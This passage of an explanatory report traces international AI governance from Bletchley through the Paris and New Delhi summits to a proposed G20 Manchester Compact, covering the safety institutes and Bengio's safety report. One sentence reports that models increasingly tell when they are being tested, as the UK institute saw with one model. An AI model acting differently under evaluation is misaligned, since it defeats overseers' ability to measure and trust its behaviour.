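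The UK institute has also moved closer to its head of government, so proximity alone does not explain the worry. The American centre is in a much weaker position. It gets $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired them within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to fill in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. By then OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had called for it to get more money and support.

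The centre still publishes some work. Its draft guidance on uplift appeared on 24 November and is open for comment until February 2027. NIST also lists published assessments of Chinese models from 2026, including DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, signed the Seoul safety commitments under its former name, Zhipu. An unfavourable report on a leading American model would be a better test of the centre's independence, because publishing a foreign rival's weaknesses is politically easy.

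### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley has changed less than the institutes. Yoshua Bengio still chairs it, and the UK institute provides its secretariat. Independent researchers write the text and have the final say over its content, while governments' nominees only advise them. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, advisers were nominated by the EU, the United Nations, the OECD and thirty countries, including Britain, the US, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. China therefore stayed involved through the report, although it had not signed the Seoul statement on risk thresholds.

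About a hundred experts contributed to the 2025 edition, which covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can reduce them. The risks fell into three groups. Malicious use included fraud, cyber-attacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions included unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. The third group was wider effects on society, such as lost jobs, the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries, and damage to privacy and the environment. This range was much broader than Sunak's own list of dangers, which partly answers the criticism that he cared only about distant catastrophes.

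The 2025 edition of the report Sunak started also described an "evidence dilemma" that bears directly on his case for gathering evidence before legislating. It gave equal space to the dangers of acting too early and of waiting. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, while those that wait for strong proof may find that a risk has already become serious, because AI can improve in sudden leaps.

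AI was moving too fast for a yearly review, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second full edition, published in February 2026, had a narrower scope and concentrated on risks emerging at the frontier, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It also covered AI's effects on jobs and people's autonomy, but no longer had separate chapters on bias and the environment. It found that models had become more likely to tell when they were being tested, which is awkward for every institute in the network. The UK institute later saw this with GPT-6.2 Astra.

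More than thirty countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU, backed the report's 2026 edition. Bengio said the US had commented on drafts but did not support the final version. The government with the most influence over the leading developers has therefore not endorsed the shared account of the risks that Sunak wanted, though its absence does not weaken the science.

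## The summits after Bletchley, from Paris to the 2027 G20 plan

Sunak founded the summits so that governments could discuss the dangers of frontier AI. Governments kept meeting after he left office, but the subject changed. The French hosts of the February 2025 summit wanted to attract investment, and a year later the Indian hosts wanted to show what AI could do for developing countries. Sunak spoke in New Delhi, mostly about getting more people to use AI. In November 2026, Andy Burnham tried to revive the original subject through the G20.

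### Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS, and France announced more than €109 billion in promised investment. President Emmanuel Macron promoted his country's plentiful electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

The organisers gave catastrophic risks little room. According to *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a scathing article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", and Yoshua Bengio's safety report got only a side event. Many companies had by then published the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, but CSIS noted that none of them presented one at the summit, where they showed off new products instead.

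The summit's declaration, the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on jobs, sustainability, and international cooperation. The practical measures were modest. Some participants launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

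Much of this was compatible with Bletchley. The 2023 declaration also mentions human rights, fairness, bias and the needs of developing countries. But its signatories singled out frontier models for special concern, while the Paris statement never mentions frontier models, biotechnology, loss of control or catastrophic harm. The Paris signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the companies' voluntary commitments. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", which roughly means misinformation. The statement also contains none of the proposals for shared risk thresholds that governments had promised at Seoul.

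Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. They included China, India and some poorer countries that had not been at Bletchley, such as Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal. This partly answered the complaint that Sunak's summit had left out most of the world. However, six of the 28 Bletchley countries did not sign. Britain and the United States got the attention, but Wildeford pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines were missing too.

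### The American refusal

The US government gave no official reason for refusing to sign, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech left little doubt about its attitude. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", he told the leaders, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He had come to talk about opportunity, and he made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the US wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
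- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive and create jobs, and would never replace human beings.

Vance attacked the EU's rules on online content and privacy, and said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also warned against partnership with authoritarian regimes while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Vance left after his speech.

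CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. But in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green observed that Vance and the signatories both wanted to help workers and to stop a few large companies dominating the market. The scholars doubted that the Trump administration would act on either aim.

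### The British refusal

Britain gave almost the opposite explanation. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but found that it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Ministers kept to this wording, and Twycross (2025), who had answered a question on the subject in the House of Lords, repeated it almost word for word in a letter that July.

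The complaint about security is accurate, since national security does not appear in the Paris statement. The complaint about governance is also accurate, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to sign. The Paris signatories listed many existing initiatives, from the UN to the G7, without saying which should do what, but the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain had drafted as host, was hardly clearer. It repeatedly left the work to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives".

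A country could refuse to sign and still support AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign because it found the statement vague and unambitious. If the British government's stated reasons were sincere, its objection was closer to the institute's than to Vance's.

But ministers explained themselves badly. The minister responsible for AI said on the day that there were parts of the agreement "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). That suggests an objection to something in the text, whereas the official complaint was about what the text left out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

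Members of the House of Lords did not get a specific answer either. In February a peer asked whether the government meant to suggest any amendments. Lord Vallance, the science minister, gave the standard explanation and named none (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April Baroness Kramer asked which words Britain had wanted removed, and he offered to write to her with the details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). The published statement was identical to a draft that Transformer had leaked the week before, so if Britain did press for tougher language in those last days, it did not succeed.

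Many people suspected that Britain had simply followed Washington. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) cited reports from before the summit closed that Britain would stay out because the US had objected to the words "sustainable and inclusive". Like Rachovitsa, Tasioulas and colleagues saw an alignment with the US, but they thought the refusal also came from an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The government also had a motive to refuse, because it was trying to stay on good terms with Trump, who was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

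Downing Street denied it, saying the decision was about Britain's own national interest. The prime minister's spokesman also said he was "not aware of the US reasons or position", which is hard to believe when Vance had just given his speech and the press had been reporting American objections. Better evidence for the denial is that Britain joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity. A government copying Washington's objections would probably have stayed out of the coalition.

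The two governments therefore seem to have disliked different things about the statement. It is still unclear whether Britain would have refused alone, because a country can usually sign a weak declaration and say it wishes the text were stronger, and Britain may have found it easier to refuse alongside the United States.

### What researchers and campaigners made of Paris

People worried about catastrophic risks were the angriest. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, called the leaked draft's failure to address these risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said the statement's weakness had led countries not to sign (Davies 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*).

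Dario Amodei called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by Anthropic. He wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help measure AI's risks, including through outside evaluators. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI, which would suit an American developer, but his first two requests would have put new demands on his own company.

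Others thought the summit had neglected the harm AI was already doing. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with real-world risks, or with the unequal access to computing power that holds poorer countries back. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique thought words such as "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without a shared understanding of them, though she had some hope for the energy observatory. She said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

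A third group was glad that the Paris summit gave existential risk less prominence. Tasioulas and colleagues welcomed the move from Bletchley's "rhetoric" towards work, human rights and sustainability, although they too called the summit a missed opportunity because the democracies had failed to agree on regulation. Tech Policy Press' *AI safety met the guillotine in Paris* argued that Britain and the US should have signed the statement because it marginalised speculative risks.

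Andrew Dudfield of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact said the refusal risked undercutting the country's "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and ethical AI. That credibility came largely from Bletchley. But signing would have meant endorsing a statement that dropped most of what Sunak had wanted governments to discuss, and the statement damaged his project more than Britain's refusal to sign it.

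Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. But the summits continued. Britain promised to remain an "active and eager participant", and India had already agreed to host the next one.

### New Delhi and Sunak's change of emphasis

India held the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first in the series in a developing country. The hosts organised it around people, planet and progress. One of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, while the others covered subjects such as economic growth, skills, science and access to AI resources. More than twenty heads of state attended, as did the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An accompanying expo had over 300 exhibitors.

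Critics said India, like France, had treated the summit mainly as a trade event. They also objected that company heads had their own high-level meeting with government leaders, while labour leaders and human rights defenders did not. The emphasis on development made sense, because a country short of doctors and teachers has more to gain from useful AI than a rich country does. But it left even less time for the risks that had brought governments to Bletchley.

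Sunak gave a keynote speech on 19 February. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), he said that the first summit had begun with safety because there were "new risks" to avoid. He also said he was proud that the leading companies now worked with the UK institute to test models before release, "ensuring their safety". The claim about ensuring safety is too strong, because the institute does not certify any system as safe.

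He then turned to what he called "everyday AI". Companies and countries were racing to achieve artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, but Sunak thought the race to spread AI through the economy mattered more. The biggest winners, he said, would be those who "adopt, adopt, adopt". He borrowed an example from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Printing with movable type began in Mainz, Germany, but the Dutch Republic gained most from it and became Europe's great publisher. Sunak compared San Francisco to Mainz and India to the Dutch Republic.

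Most of his examples were about poverty. He described a text-message service that gives health advice to three million pregnant women in Kenya at 74 cents a patient, and a tutoring programme that he said had doubled the rate at which half a million Indian pupils learn. He did not dwell on any of the dangers he had listed at the Royal Society in 2023.

Sunak had come to see safety largely as a way to win trust. He argued that people do not adopt a technology that frightens them, so a country has to show that AI is safe before it can enjoy the benefits. Peter Kyle had defended the institute in much the same way when he renamed it. The day before the keynote, at an event hosted by Carnegie India, Sunak said that better public services would do most to win people over and that AI had to become a central responsibility of government, according to Eastern Eye's *India well positioned to lead AI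 adoption with deep talent pool* (2026).

He was less optimistic in Britain, where he told The House magazine, in an interview published in the first half of 2026, that AI might destroy jobs faster than it created them. He said earlier technologies had disrupted one kind of work at a time, leaving people other jobs to move to, but AI was affecting many kinds at once and spreading much faster. He thought it "not an implausible outcome" that this time would be different, and suggested changing the tax system to favour labour (Elliott, 2026, *Rishi Sunak On AI*).

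Sunak said Starmer's ministers were broadly doing the right things, though Elliott had the impression that Sunak thought Starmer lacked the capacity to make AI a real priority. Sunak said a prime minister can push through only a handful of personal priorities, and that AI should be one of three. He admitted that he had fallen short himself: "I wish I had done more on it." He also said he wished he had spoken to the country more about the coming change and reassured anxious people.

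By then Sunak had paid advisory posts at Anthropic and Microsoft, which had both joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. He was praising voluntary testing while working for companies that prefer it to mandatory testing, or at least benefit from it. Elliott described him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay".

Some of what Sunak said fits that description. He warned that if Western mistrust of AI persisted, its benefits would be lost because AI would be "regulated or banned or just not adopted". At Bletchley he had said binding requirements would probably be necessary eventually. But the posts cannot explain all of his enthusiasm for adoption, because he had argued for a presumption in favour of innovation while still prime minister. His warning about jobs is also awkward for a company selling AI to employers, although Amodei has given a similar warning.

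### The Manchester Compact

Burnham went back to the dangers. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that countries had to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 to adopt a Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
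- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All four have roots in Bletchley, where governments worried about control and misuse, encouraged developers to be open, and hoped AI would do good. The compact would go further on incidents and outside checks. The Bletchley Declaration has no provision for reporting incidents, and independent testing appeared only in a separate agreement.

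| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 | Manchester Compact, proposed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Unequal access, market concentration, energy use, jobs | Loss of control, including over AI that improves itself; misuse |
| Developers | Encouraged to be open about dangerous abilities | Voluntary commitments noted | Would disclose risks and report incidents |
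| Outside checks on frontier models | Left to a separate agreement | None | Independent experts |
| Britain, the US and China | All three agreed | Only China signed | No agreement yet |

The guardrails are still only headings, and Burnham has not said who would choose the independent experts or what would happen to a company that turned them away. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because the text lacked practical clarity, and other governments could now make the same complaint about the compact. The UK institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may fill some of the gaps. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He had already questioned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of their research, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

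Washington is the larger obstacle, because most of the leading developers are American. Vance objected in Paris to foreign governments burdening those companies, and the American testing centre has orders to guard against such foreign rules. The US would not endorse even the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, which imposed no obligations, and a compact that let independent experts inspect OpenAI or Anthropic would require much more.

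China has been more willing to sign, but only general statements. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, but stayed out of both the testing agreement and the Seoul plan for risk thresholds. The compact's third guardrail is the kind of commitment China has avoided. Each country would also have to trust that the other's companies were submitting to honest checks, and Vance had told the Paris summit that partnering with authoritarian regimes is never worthwhile. Moving the question to the G20 adds another difficulty because its members include Russia, which was not at Bletchley.

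Eight months before Burnham's announcement, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that rapid progress might become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing had become too great. Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state benefits, suggested the use of AI. The attack persuaded him to order a review of every department's cyber defences. But a suspected AI attack on one British ministry is unlikely to change minds in Washington or Beijing.
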